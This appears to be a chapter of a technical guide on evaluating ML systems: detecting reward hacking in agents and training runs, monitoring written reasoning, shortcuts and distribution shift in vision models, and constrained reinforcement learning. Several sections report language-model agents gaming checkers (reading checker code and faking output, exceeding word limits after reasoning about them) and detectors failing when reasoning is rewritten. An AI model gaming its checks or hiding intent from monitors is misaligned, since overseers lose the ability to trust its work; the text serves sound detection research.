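Suppose the trusted warehouse robot stops for a nearby person 90% of the time and a new robot stops 10% of the time. The distance between their action probabilities in that situation is 0.40. If people are nearby in 1% of situations and the robots otherwise act alike, the mean distance is 0.004. Now suppose a harmless robot differs from the trusted one only in choosing the left side of the aisle 80% of the time instead of 90%, and does so in every situation. Its mean distance is 0.01, so a detector based on the mean would rank it as more suspicious than the dangerous robot. The range, or the largest distance minus the smallest, is 0.40 for the dangerous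 robot and 0 for the harmless one.

Pan and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guessed at random would score 50%.

| Task | Policies tested | Bad policies | Mean distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
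| Merge, ontological | 23 | 7 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, ontological | 13 | 6 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither detector is reliable, since each is close to guessing on at least one task and an assessor would not know in advance which to use. A third detector, based on a different distance, scored 45.2% on the COVID-19 task. The scores are also rough, because the first task has only 21 pairs of a bad and an acceptable policy, so one pair changes the score by almost 5 points. One of the researchers labelled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made detection easier.

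This approach needs no examples of reward hacking, so it is not limited to known kinds. Its weakness is that a policy can also differ from the trusted one because it is better.

### Classifying whole trajectories

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a detector on trajectories, each the full record of one attempt at a task. The trajectories came from Terminal-Wrench, a collection in which language-model agents attempt command-line tasks and an automatic checker marks the result. In a typical hack, the agent reads the checker's code and then produces the expected output without doing the work.

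They trained their detector, a small network, on a laptop using about 5,700 trajectories labelled for whether the agent hacked, whether it earned the reward and whether someone had told it to hack. They then tested it on 690 trajectories from other tasks. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of honest trajectories, it caught 185 of 223 hacks (83%). On an easier subset, it caught 91%, while the language model GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, caught 71%. They roughly estimate that the network costs about one ten-thousandth as much per trajectory as GPT-5.4.

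Most of the evidence was in the agents' written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept only the commands and their results, the detector caught 9% of hacks. A new detector that they trained without reasoning caught 23%. The warehouse robot writes no reasoning, so 23% is the more relevant figure for it, although command-line tasks are a distant comparison. The original detector also missed seven of 30 hacks it had caught before, after another model rewrote their reasoning in neutral language.

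The detector was tested on new tasks, but with kinds of hack it had already seen in training. Terminal-Wrench sorts its hacks into 11 categories, and a stricter test would leave one category out of training and then check whether the detector could catch it. The agents had also hacked because they were instructed to. Belenky and colleagues dropped 1,246 trajectories in which the agent mentioned those instructions, but agents that discover a hack through training may still behave differently.

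### Dating the start of hacking

A detector is most useful if it flags reward hacking soon after it begins. To test for this, researchers need training runs in which they know when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built such runs by adding a known flaw to the reward.

A language model was trained to follow instructions or answer health questions. A second language model gave each answer a clean score using a rubric (a list of criteria). Another judge added 0.5 points if the answer had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a fixed format or self-praise. The first model was trained on the combined score. The clean score served as the independent measure, although it is still a model's output and can be wrong.

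Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first training step at which the average gap between total and clean score passed a threshold and the feature appeared in a minimum share of the top-scoring answers. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that about 20% of answers earn it. The team tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common starting step. Hacking began in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. It started earlier when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. In the run that rewarded a fixed format, the 12 combinations gave starting steps from 301 to 443, so the measured start depended partly on the choice of thresholds.

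They then gave the training logs to a language-model agent that could sample answers and run its own statistics. The agent received the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the clean scores or the added feature. It misdated the hacking by an average of 20 steps per run, compared with 33 to 70 steps for general-purpose coding agents. Two simpler monitors, which checked 16 training steps one at a time, each found no hacking in three of the six runs.

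One version of the agent dated the hacking in a self-praise run to within a step but wrongly attributed it to a formatting template. An engineer who trusted that explanation would have repaired the wrong part of the reward. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, because all six runs contained hacking. Wang and colleagues had two runs without hacking and could have included them.

They advise human auditors to find a suspicious habit, measure how common it is at widely spaced steps, and then look closely at the period when it increases. In an early trial, an agent that mostly compared the first and last steps put the start of hacking at step 631, but the reference start was step 116.

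### Monitoring written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can monitor that text for signs of reward hacking. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether the text stays informative when the reward is wrong. For each combination of three models and three tasks, they trained one copy of the model on a correct reward and another on a misspecified one.

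In the first task, the prompt set a word limit, but the model earned the misspecified reward only if its answer exceeded that limit. In the second, the model had to compare two answers that people liked equally, and the reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model wrote programs and earned the reward only if they passed some tests and failed others.

The copies with the misspecified reward hacked in 87% of their answers on average, compared with 5% for the others. A monitor that received the task and the reasoning, but not the final answer, flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the first task, models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times too much. A more capable monitor helped only when the reasoning contained a clue, such as a draft of the faulty program.

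This finding concerns reasoning as evidence, and an assessor who could see the answers could have caught the first hack by counting words. The finding still matters for detectors like the one from Belenky and colleagues, which rely heavily on reasoning and were trained on agents instructed to hack.

As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt also gave another model a selection of answers with their rewards and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. They then retrained the original model from the start, with the description in half of its prompts, so that it learned to mention the reward in its reasoning. The monitor then flagged 85% of hacks, but it also flagged more of the honest answers, especially in comparisons between pairs of answers. The description may be more useful to an assessor than the retrained model. According to one description, the reward favoured Gemini's answer regardless of quality,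 which anyone who knew the purpose of the task would recognise as a flaw.

| Method | Needed in advance | Test on new kinds of hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a trusted policy (Pan and colleagues) | A policy that people have checked | Yes, since it learns from no examples |
| Trajectory classifier (Belenky and colleagues) | Thousands of labelled trajectories | No, only on new tasks |
| Agent that searches training logs (Wang and colleagues) | Answers and scores from throughout training, and the rubrics | In part, since it has tools for known shortcuts |
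| Monitor of reasoning (Yan and Hewitt) | The intended task and the reasoning | Yes, on three planned hacks |

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an assessor runs a detector on 10,000 trajectories, of which 100 are hacks. The detector catches 90% of the hacks and wrongly flags 5% of the honest trajectories. It therefore flags 90 hacks and 495 honest trajectories, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are real.

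In general, if a share b of trajectories are hacks, and the detector catches a share t of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

| Share of trajectories that are hacks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
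| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

A detector's alarms can therefore be less reliable in practice than published results suggest. About a third of the test trajectories in Belenky and colleagues' study were hacks, so about 89% of the alarms at their 5% threshold were correct. If 1% of trajectories were hacks, 14% of the alarms would be correct.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, both detectors would flag 81 hacks and about 25 honest trajectories, so 76% of the trajectories flagged by both would be hacks. Belenky and colleagues found much more overlap. On a sample with 167 hacks, their detector without reasoning caught only seven that the full detector missed, and it added 43 false alarms.

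A precision of 15% is far too low if alarms automatically stop a robot several times an hour, but it is quite good for an assessor who wants to know whether the reward is flawed. At five minutes each, a reviewer could check all 585 alarms in about 49 hours and would find 90 hacks, compared with about six if they spent the same time on random trajectories. A few confirmed hacks of the same kind are enough to justify sending the reward back to the engineers.

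The number of alarms is much weaker evidence. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5.85% would also produce 585 alarms if there were no hacks.

### What the score alone cannot reveal

Nobody can tell a misspecified reward from a correct one by its score without some independent access to the goal. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for a checker that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. Their result holds even for a monitor that can use the whole training record, including every prompt, answer, reward and model parameter.

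The proof compares two definitions of a correct answer that both fit the checker. Under one, everything the checker accepts is correct, and under the other, some of it is wrong. Training uses the checker and not the definition, so it produces the same record in both cases. Any monitor that uses only the record therefore raises alarms equally often in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

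Suppose the warehouse robot often sets boxes down upside down. This is harmless if the warehouse ships books, but it ruins the order if the warehouse ships open trays of seedlings. The robot's logs and rewards could be identical in both cases, so more logs would not help us detect whether the reward is misspecified.

The result applies only to monitors that must work for every possible definition of the goal, so it is less discouraging than it sounds. A person who knows that the boxes contain seedlings can rule out most definitions at once. The detectors described above also depend on outside knowledge, which comes from labelled hacks, people's approval of a trusted policy, or what a language model has learned about the purpose of such tasks.

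Expert review of samples is the most direct way to add that knowledge. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for its ending. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited accepted answers and adjusted training to make the wrong ones less likely. The share of correct answers rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. A quarter is probably too few for a task with many rare shortcuts, because these audits were always right and the hint offered one obvious shortcut.

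Reviewers can find more hacks by sampling mostly from the trajectories with the highest reward. Suppose 100 of 10,000 trajectories contain hacks, and 80 of those are among the 500 with the highest reward. A random sample of 100 from those 500 will contain about 16 hacks, compared with about one in a random sample of 100 from all 10,000. Some of the sample should still come from the other trajectories, in case a hack earns only an ordinary reward.

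People seem to recognise a shortcut consistently once they know what it is. Five researchers on Wang and colleagues' team independently rated 120 answers without knowing which point in training each came from. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least three agreed on every answer. But they had a definition of the shortcut to refer to, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have discovered it. For the warehouse, at least one reviewer should be a packer who knows what a spoiled order looks like.

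The assessor can use a trusted policy to select moments for review, sending reviewers those at which the new robot's actions differ most from the trusted one's and asking whether each difference is an improvement. The engineers should not also train the robot to avoid these alarms unless they have another check, because, as Pan and colleagues warn, training would then favour behaviour that the detector misses. The comparison can also miss faults that people overlooked when they approved the trusted policy. If the trusted robot also turns seedlings upside down, the comparison will show no difference at those moments.

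## Testing whether a vision system achieves the goal

A pedestrian detector can have a sensible loss, accurate labels and a well-chosen metric and still fail on the road. It may rely on a clue that predicts the label only in the training data. It may also do badly on a group of cases too small to change the average score much, or encounter conditions that differ from those in training. An ordinary test set often misses all of these problems because engineers usually take it from the same recordings as the training set.

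### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. Suppose the van's engineers have few frames of people stepping into the road, so they stage 5,000 of them on a closed street lined with orange cones. They take another 5,000 frames, without pedestrians, from ordinary deliveries. Cones are bright and always the same shape, so the network can reduce its loss more easily by detecting cones than by detecting people. The held-back test frames come from the same two sources, so the detector does well on them too. On a street without cones, the detector's score stays low when somebody steps into the road, and at roadworks the cones make the van brake even when nobody is there.

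The best-known early evidence comes from medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two sources. The researchers trained a network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai and kept the Indiana images for testing. They measured the network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

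| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals' images together than on either hospital's alone because the hospital itself predicts pneumonia. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. Roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases in the joint test set came from Mount Sinai, and roughly 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. If you pick one image with pneumonia and one without, ranking by hospital puts them in the right order about 73% of the time. About 25% of the time both images come from the same hospital, which counts as half right, so the AUC is about 0.86.

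The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore mostly shows that the first figure was inflated. Indiana also had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figure is imprecise. A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that the network used the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, each with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had 5% pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH had 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

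It would have been difficult to remove the clues to which hospital an image came from. A separate network recognised 99.95% of NIH images as coming from NIH, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

During the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on data with an even stronger version of this flaw, in which all the positive images came from one source and all the negatives from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the approach with 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their network lost about half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia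 in Spain. When they trained on the Spanish images instead, performance again fell on the other dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Using simpler networks or stricter labels did not help.

To check what the network was using, the researchers took one COVID-19-positive image and one negative image and swapped the small markers that show which side is left or right. The swap raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative image about a millionfold, a bigger change than almost any of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. The test used only one pair of images, but its result agreed with maps of the regions that most influenced the network's output, which often highlighted the markers.

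### Subgroups that the average conceals

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in NIH chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube commonly used to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the test images for drains and found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated. The network tended to miss untreated patients, who are in much more danger.

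In that example a shortcut caused the gap, but a system can also do badly on a subgroup because it is rare, hard to see or poorly labelled. Another network in the study found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the 38 that were subtle. By these percentages, it missed about 12 fractures, seven of them in the neck of the thigh bone, so 13% of the cases accounted for more than half of the misses.

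Some gaps in performance don't matter much. On a set of limb X-rays, the labels identified only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease, and a network trained on them had an AUC of 0.76 for that condition, compared with 0.91 overall. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think this gap is unlikely to affect patients, because the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

### Distribution shift

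Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used. The simplest kind is a change in how often each condition occurs. Suppose the van's engineers test the detector on 10,000 encounters with pedestrians.

| Condition | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 1 | 0.011% |
| Night | 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% |

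The pooled miss rate of 0.08% is below the target of 0.1%. But if 40% of real encounters occur at night, the expected rate is

0.6 × 0.011% + 0.4 × 0.7% ≈ 0.29%

which is nearly three times the target. The detector fails the target whenever more than about 13% of encounters happen at night.

The effect on collisions can be even larger. The fleet's 10,000 encounters per 100 million km would include about 28 night-time misses. If the driver catches half of those, as in the earlier example, about 14 people would be hit, but the fleet is allowed at most one serious collision.

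If a share πᶜ of encounters occurs in condition c and the detector misses a fraction mᶜ of those encounters, the overall miss rate is the sum of πᶜ × mᶜ over all conditions. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, use this formula for a lidar detector, which senses objects with laser pulses. They point out that a system that meets its limit in every condition will meet it under any mix of conditions, provided that the cases within each condition resemble those in the test.

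That condition can easily fail. Suppose 800 of the test's night encounters were under street lamps, with one miss, and 200 were on unlit roads, with six. If half of the fleet's night encounters are on unlit roads, its night-time miss rate is about 1.6%, not 0.7%. Splitting the test results by day and night would still hide this difference.

Recalculating the mix also doesn't help with a condition that the test never included, such as snow. Conditions can change even at a single site. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 detector had an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays collected at one institution up to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran until January 2022. The two sets overlap in time, so the passage of time may not fully explain the drop.

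### Models that test alike and behave differently

Suppose the engineers retrain the detector with the same code and data, changing only the random starting values of its parameters. The second version also misses 8 of the 10,000 encounters, but 7 of them are by day and 1 is at night. With 40% of encounters at night, its expected miss rate is about 0.09%, which meets the target, while the first version's is nearly three times the target. The pooled test gives no reason to prefer either version because both miss the same total number of encounters.

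In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour et al. (2022) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct models that perform equally well in testing. They found practical consequences in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, genomics and the prediction of clinical risk from health records. According to Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, behaviour in use can vary between training runs even after engineers have dealt with better-known problems such as poorly chosen data.

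Underspecification means that evidence about one trained model may not apply to another from the same pipeline. If the engineers retrain the van's detector to fix a small fault, they need to repeat the night-time tests, even if the overall score is unchanged. Because trained versions vary, the engineers can also train ten and choose the one that does best in the difficult conditions, but they then need fresh data for the final test.

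### Whether large pretrained models solve these problems

Engineers now often take a network already trained on a very large collection of images and adapt it to their task. This should help with some kinds of distribution shift, because a network trained on many images of streets at night may need fewer night-time frames from the vans.

There is less reason to expect pretraining to prevent shortcuts. The networks in the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies had already trained on ImageNet, a large database of ordinary photographs, and still learned to rely on the wrong clues. Modern pretrained models have trained on far more images, but if every staged frame contains both a pedestrian and a cone, pretraining can only make one of them easier to learn, and the network still can't learn from the labels which one matters.

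Flaws in test data can make it hard to measure whether a vision system has improved. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* (2026) tested several networks, including RETFound, a large model pretrained on retinal images, on seven categories of eye condition. The researchers then audited their data and found that the images of diabetic retinopathy came from a collection stored at a width of 1,024 pixels, while the other images were 512 pixels wide. A rule based only on width correctly separated retinopathy from the rest in 11,221 of 11,223 images. Resizing the images to a common width could still leave a difference in sharpness that a network could use. High accuracy on these images is therefore poor evidence that any of the networks recognised the disease, and the researchers rebuilt the dataset.

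Researchers are also developing ways to look for shortcuts in embeddings, the lists of numbers that such networks produce from images. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for doing this in medical imaging. A detector that started from a pretrained model should still undergo all the tests below.

### External data and tests for shortcuts

The most direct test is to run the system on data collected somewhere else. For the vans, this means recordings from another city, made with different cameras and labelled by a different team. This would immediately expose the problem with the orange cones.

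Testing on external data cannot expose a shortcut that also works on that data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals almost as well as at the old ones. If more men than women in both datasets had COVID-19, a network could use sex alone to improve its accuracy on both. They concluded that only a minority of their network's performance came from real signs of the disease. Similarly, if most pedestrians in both the training and test cities are on zebra crossings, a detector that relies on the stripes could pass the test.

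The van's engineers could separate such clues by editing images, removing the stripes from some frames and adding them to others without changing the people. Testers can also change the labels. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) describes tests on images from a second British hospital trust and a Spanish hospital, followed by a test in which other kinds of pneumonia also count as positive. A network that does just as well with this broader definition has probably learned to detect pneumonia in general.

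Engineers can also test the dataset before they train the detector. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each pick up one suspected clue, such as the sharpness or contrast of an X-ray. If such a network can separate positive from negative images better than chance, the clue is a possible shortcut. The tests found both of these shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain shortcuts that nobody thought to test for.

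### Reporting by subgroup and searching for new ones

Reporting results by subgroup is simple if the test set records which subgroup each case belongs to. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) advises developers to evaluate each relevant subset separately, including patients of different backgrounds and images from different scanners, and to collect the information needed to identify these subsets. For the vans, the engineers would note the lighting, weather, distance, clothing, and whether the person was walking, sitting or using a wheelchair. They should do this while filming, because it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether a dark frame came from an unlit road or a badly set camera.

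Subgroups also overlap, which can lead engineers to fix the wrong one. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) studied networks that classify regions of mammograms. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, increased the risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers allowed for breast density, race and age. Density and race had no significant association with misses. Similarly, if most of the van's night-time misses involve people in dark coats, extra night frames of people in reflective jackets would help very little.

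Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find subgroups. An expert can list them in advance and label the test set to match, which is thorough but misses any group the expert doesn't think of. A reviewer can instead look through the errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with chest drains. This takes less work and can reveal subgroups nobody expected, but a rare subgroup may produce too few errors for anyone to notice.

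The third way is to group images automatically. The researchers grouped images for which the network's internal numbers were similar, then compared the groups' error rates. In the pneumothorax images, 17% of the cases in a high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error group, so a person comparing the two groups would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The method was much less useful on the limb X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other. Grouping can find a subgroup only if the network represents it differently from other cases, and a person still has to work out what the images have in common.

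Eight misses are too few for this method to work on the van's detector. The engineers could instead group the encounters by how much time the van had left to stop when the detector triggered. Encounters that left less than 0.2 seconds to spare are much more common than misses and probably have similar causes.

### Simulated corruptions and generated edge cases

Engineers who have few real recordings of a condition, such as rain, can alter the frames they do have. They might darken a daytime frame, blur it or add streaks of rain, and increase the effect until the detector starts to miss people. Because each altered frame shows the same scene as its original, any change in the result comes from the alteration and not from a different street or pedestrian.

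Darkening daytime frames does not fully simulate night, because real conditions change more than the picture quality. A darkened frame has no glare from headlights, and its pedestrians are not wearing what people wear at night. Good results on darkened frames are therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform on real nights, but bad results are a useful warning.

Simulators can test a system in unusual situations as well as on unusual images. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used a language model to design obstacle courses for a simulated robot that uses lidar and must visit numbered tiles. A second language model criticised each course, the first revised it, and the simulator ran it. The framework then used the results either to vary courses where the robot had failed or to try something new. Hodge and colleagues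 produced 512 courses this way and 512 with each of two random methods, and ran every course 50 times.

The robot completed fewer runs successfully on the language model's courses than on either random set. Rewards were generally higher on the language model's courses, so they were not uniformly harder, but they included more extreme failures. On the worst course, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, the robot had 89 collisions in 50 runs. That description gives engineers something specific to investigate, unlike a random layout.

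The courses specify only where objects are, so they could not reveal a failure caused by low sun or a dark coat. The robot is also very different from a camera on a van. Because the method searches for failures, the share of generated cases that fail is not an estimate of how often the system will fail in use.

No combination of these tests is certain to cover every failure. In Discover's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning*, the underspecification researchers call good coverage of potential failures "a major challenge". The hazard analysis can help by giving the engineers a list of triggering conditions to test, with at least one test for each.

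### Whether a target met in one condition carries over

Patel and Jung tested whether a safety target carries over to new conditions. Their system detects cars with four separately trained networks and rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. One measure of uncertainty is how much the networks' estimates of the car's position differ, and another is how uncertain their predictions are that the car exists. The main target was for at most 1% of accepted detections to be wrong, on average across frames.

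The researchers chose a threshold in one condition and used it unchanged in another. They did this between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between two public driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, with a separate detector for each. They then used a statistical test to determine whether the target was met, was not met, or whether the result was inconclusive. They repeated the process on five random divisions of the data.

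At the 1% limit, only the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five divisions. At a looser limit of 10%, thresholds moved from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain also failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one measure of uncertainty. Moving them in the opposite direction caused no such problem.

The usual summary statistic gave no warning about rain. The AUC for separating correct from wrong detections was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain, yet the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%. Wrong detections had become more common overall and were spread differently over the frames, and AUC measures neither of these. (The rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the cause.)

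Some thresholds met the 1% target in the new condition, but none of them accepted more than 29% of the correct detections of real cars. A limit on wrong detections is similar to the van's limit on ghost braking, and a detector can meet it by detecting almost nothing. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target on missed objects, to be tested in the same conditions.

All of these results come from counting each frame as independent evidence, although consecutive frames show the same cars. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 comparisons gave a definite answer, and none of those concerned the 1% target. They calculate that showing that a system meets a 1% limit would take at least 299 independent recordings to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it, with no errors in any of them, whereas the nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings. The study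 gives stronger evidence that common datasets are too small to answer the question than that any particular threshold fails. The van's 1,000 night-time encounters may not be independent either, if the engineers recorded them on a few evenings in the same three streets.

### Is a shortcut a performance failure?

A network that detects cones is doing what its training rewarded. Unlimited frames from the same two sources would not correct this, so the objective appears to be at fault under Amodei and colleagues' test of perfect learning and infinite data.

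The result changes if the infinite data come from the places where the vans will drive. A detector that relied on cones would then have a high loss, unlike one that recognised people. If we judge the objective over the operating conditions, as with the warehouse robot and the yellow floor, the loss function was sound but the training data were unrepresentative, so the cone detector is a performance failure. The remedy is to collect frames of pedestrians on ordinary streets.

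Chest drains are a harder case because hospitals everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs, so a drain predicts the label "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung) at almost any hospital. Zech and colleagues warn that a model with such a shortcut may generalise well and still have limited clinical value. If a hospital runs the network on all its patients to find those who need treatment, the label is a poor proxy, because it applies equally to patients whom doctors have already treated. The goal is then misspecified, and adding X-rays from more hospitals would not fix it. The developers would have to label treated and untreated cases separately and make the untreated ones the target.

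If the hospital uses the same network only on new arrivals in the emergency department, few patients will have drains. The label then matches the purpose, and the network's misses are a performance failure that training on more X-rays of untreated patients could reduce. An assessor therefore can't classify a shortcut from the network and its training data alone. They also need to know who will use the system, on which cases, and for what decision.

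## Testing whether a reinforcement-learning agent stays within its constraints

Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver goods and stay at least 0.5 m from people. If its engineers combine both requirements into one reward, they have to decide in advance how many extra deliveries make up for passing too close to someone. They can instead keep the distance limit separate and train the robot to deliver as much as it can within that limit. The trained robot may still break the limit, so an assessor has to test it both in conditions like those it was trained in and in new ones.

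### How training enforces a limit

At every time step, the learning algorithm receives two numbers. The reward works as before, and the cost is 1 if the robot is less than 0.5 m from a person and 0 otherwise. Let J_r(π) be the expected total reward per shift under policy π, J_c(π) the expected total cost, and d the limit. Training looks for the policy that

maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

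In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constraints on average cost as the standard approach to safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without causing harm. They argue that designers can't tell before training which penalty in the reward will produce the safety they want, but can set a cost limit directly from a safety requirement.

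One common way to train towards such a limit uses a multiplier λ, which is a price per unit of cost. The engineers run the current policy for a batch of shifts and measure its average cost. They raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below, but never below zero:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (average cost − d))

α is a small step size. They then adjust the policy to increase J_r − λ × J_c, and repeat the process with a new batch. Suppose the agent may spend at most 5 seconds per shift too close to people, α is 0.1 and λ starts at zero.

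| Batch | Average cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 12 | +0.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.1 | 2.1 |

After the third batch, the penalty for a second spent too close to someone equals the robot's reward for 2.1 deliveries. Training set this penalty based on the limit the engineers chose.

The penalty weight changes only after violations have happened, and it can overshoot. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is instead designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. It searches only policies close to the current one, estimates the reward and the constrained quantity for each, and picks the highest-reward policy that meets the limit. If none does, the update reduces the constrained quantity as fast as possible, regardless of reward.

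*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows how this recovery step can go wrong. Suppose the best route to a packing station runs through a busy aisle, where the robot should slow down but sometimes doesn't. The fastest way to reduce violations is to stop entering the aisle, so the robot may never learn to use it safely. In the paper's small mathematical example, CPO can never raise the probability of entering above its starting value. An agent that starts at 50% therefore gets at most half the reward of the best safe policy.

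Multiplier methods have a different problem when the limit is zero. Average cost can't be negative, so λ can only rise. According to Wagner and colleagues, the result then depends heavily on λ's starting value, with unsafe behaviour if it is too low and excessive caution if it is too high.

### What Safety Gym found in 2019

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early attempt to use common tasks to compare methods for keeping agents within their constraints. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding marked danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars or moving objects. The robot is a simple point, a car or a four-legged machine called Doggo. The layout changes at random for every episode. Eighteen environments have constraints, and half of those have many more obstacles than the others.

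Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps and counted a cost of 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction. The limit was an average of 25 per episode. With one-second steps, a warehouse robot could meet that limit while being too close to someone for 25 seconds of every 17 minutes. The researchers compared two standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, with multiplier versions of both and with CPO. The results are averaged over all 18 environments, with PPO's result set to 1.

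| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods came close to meeting the limit but lost two-thirds or more of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward, but most of the excess over the limit also remained, which contradicted earlier results favouring CPO. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and infer that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. They also tuned each method by hand and ran each only three times per environment, so the large gaps are more reliable than the exact figures.

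With the Doggo robot, the Lagrange-multiplier versions of PPO and TRPO earned 0% and 5% of the reward that standard PPO earned. A robot that barely does its task can meet almost any safety limit, so an assessor should always consider constraint violations and reward together.

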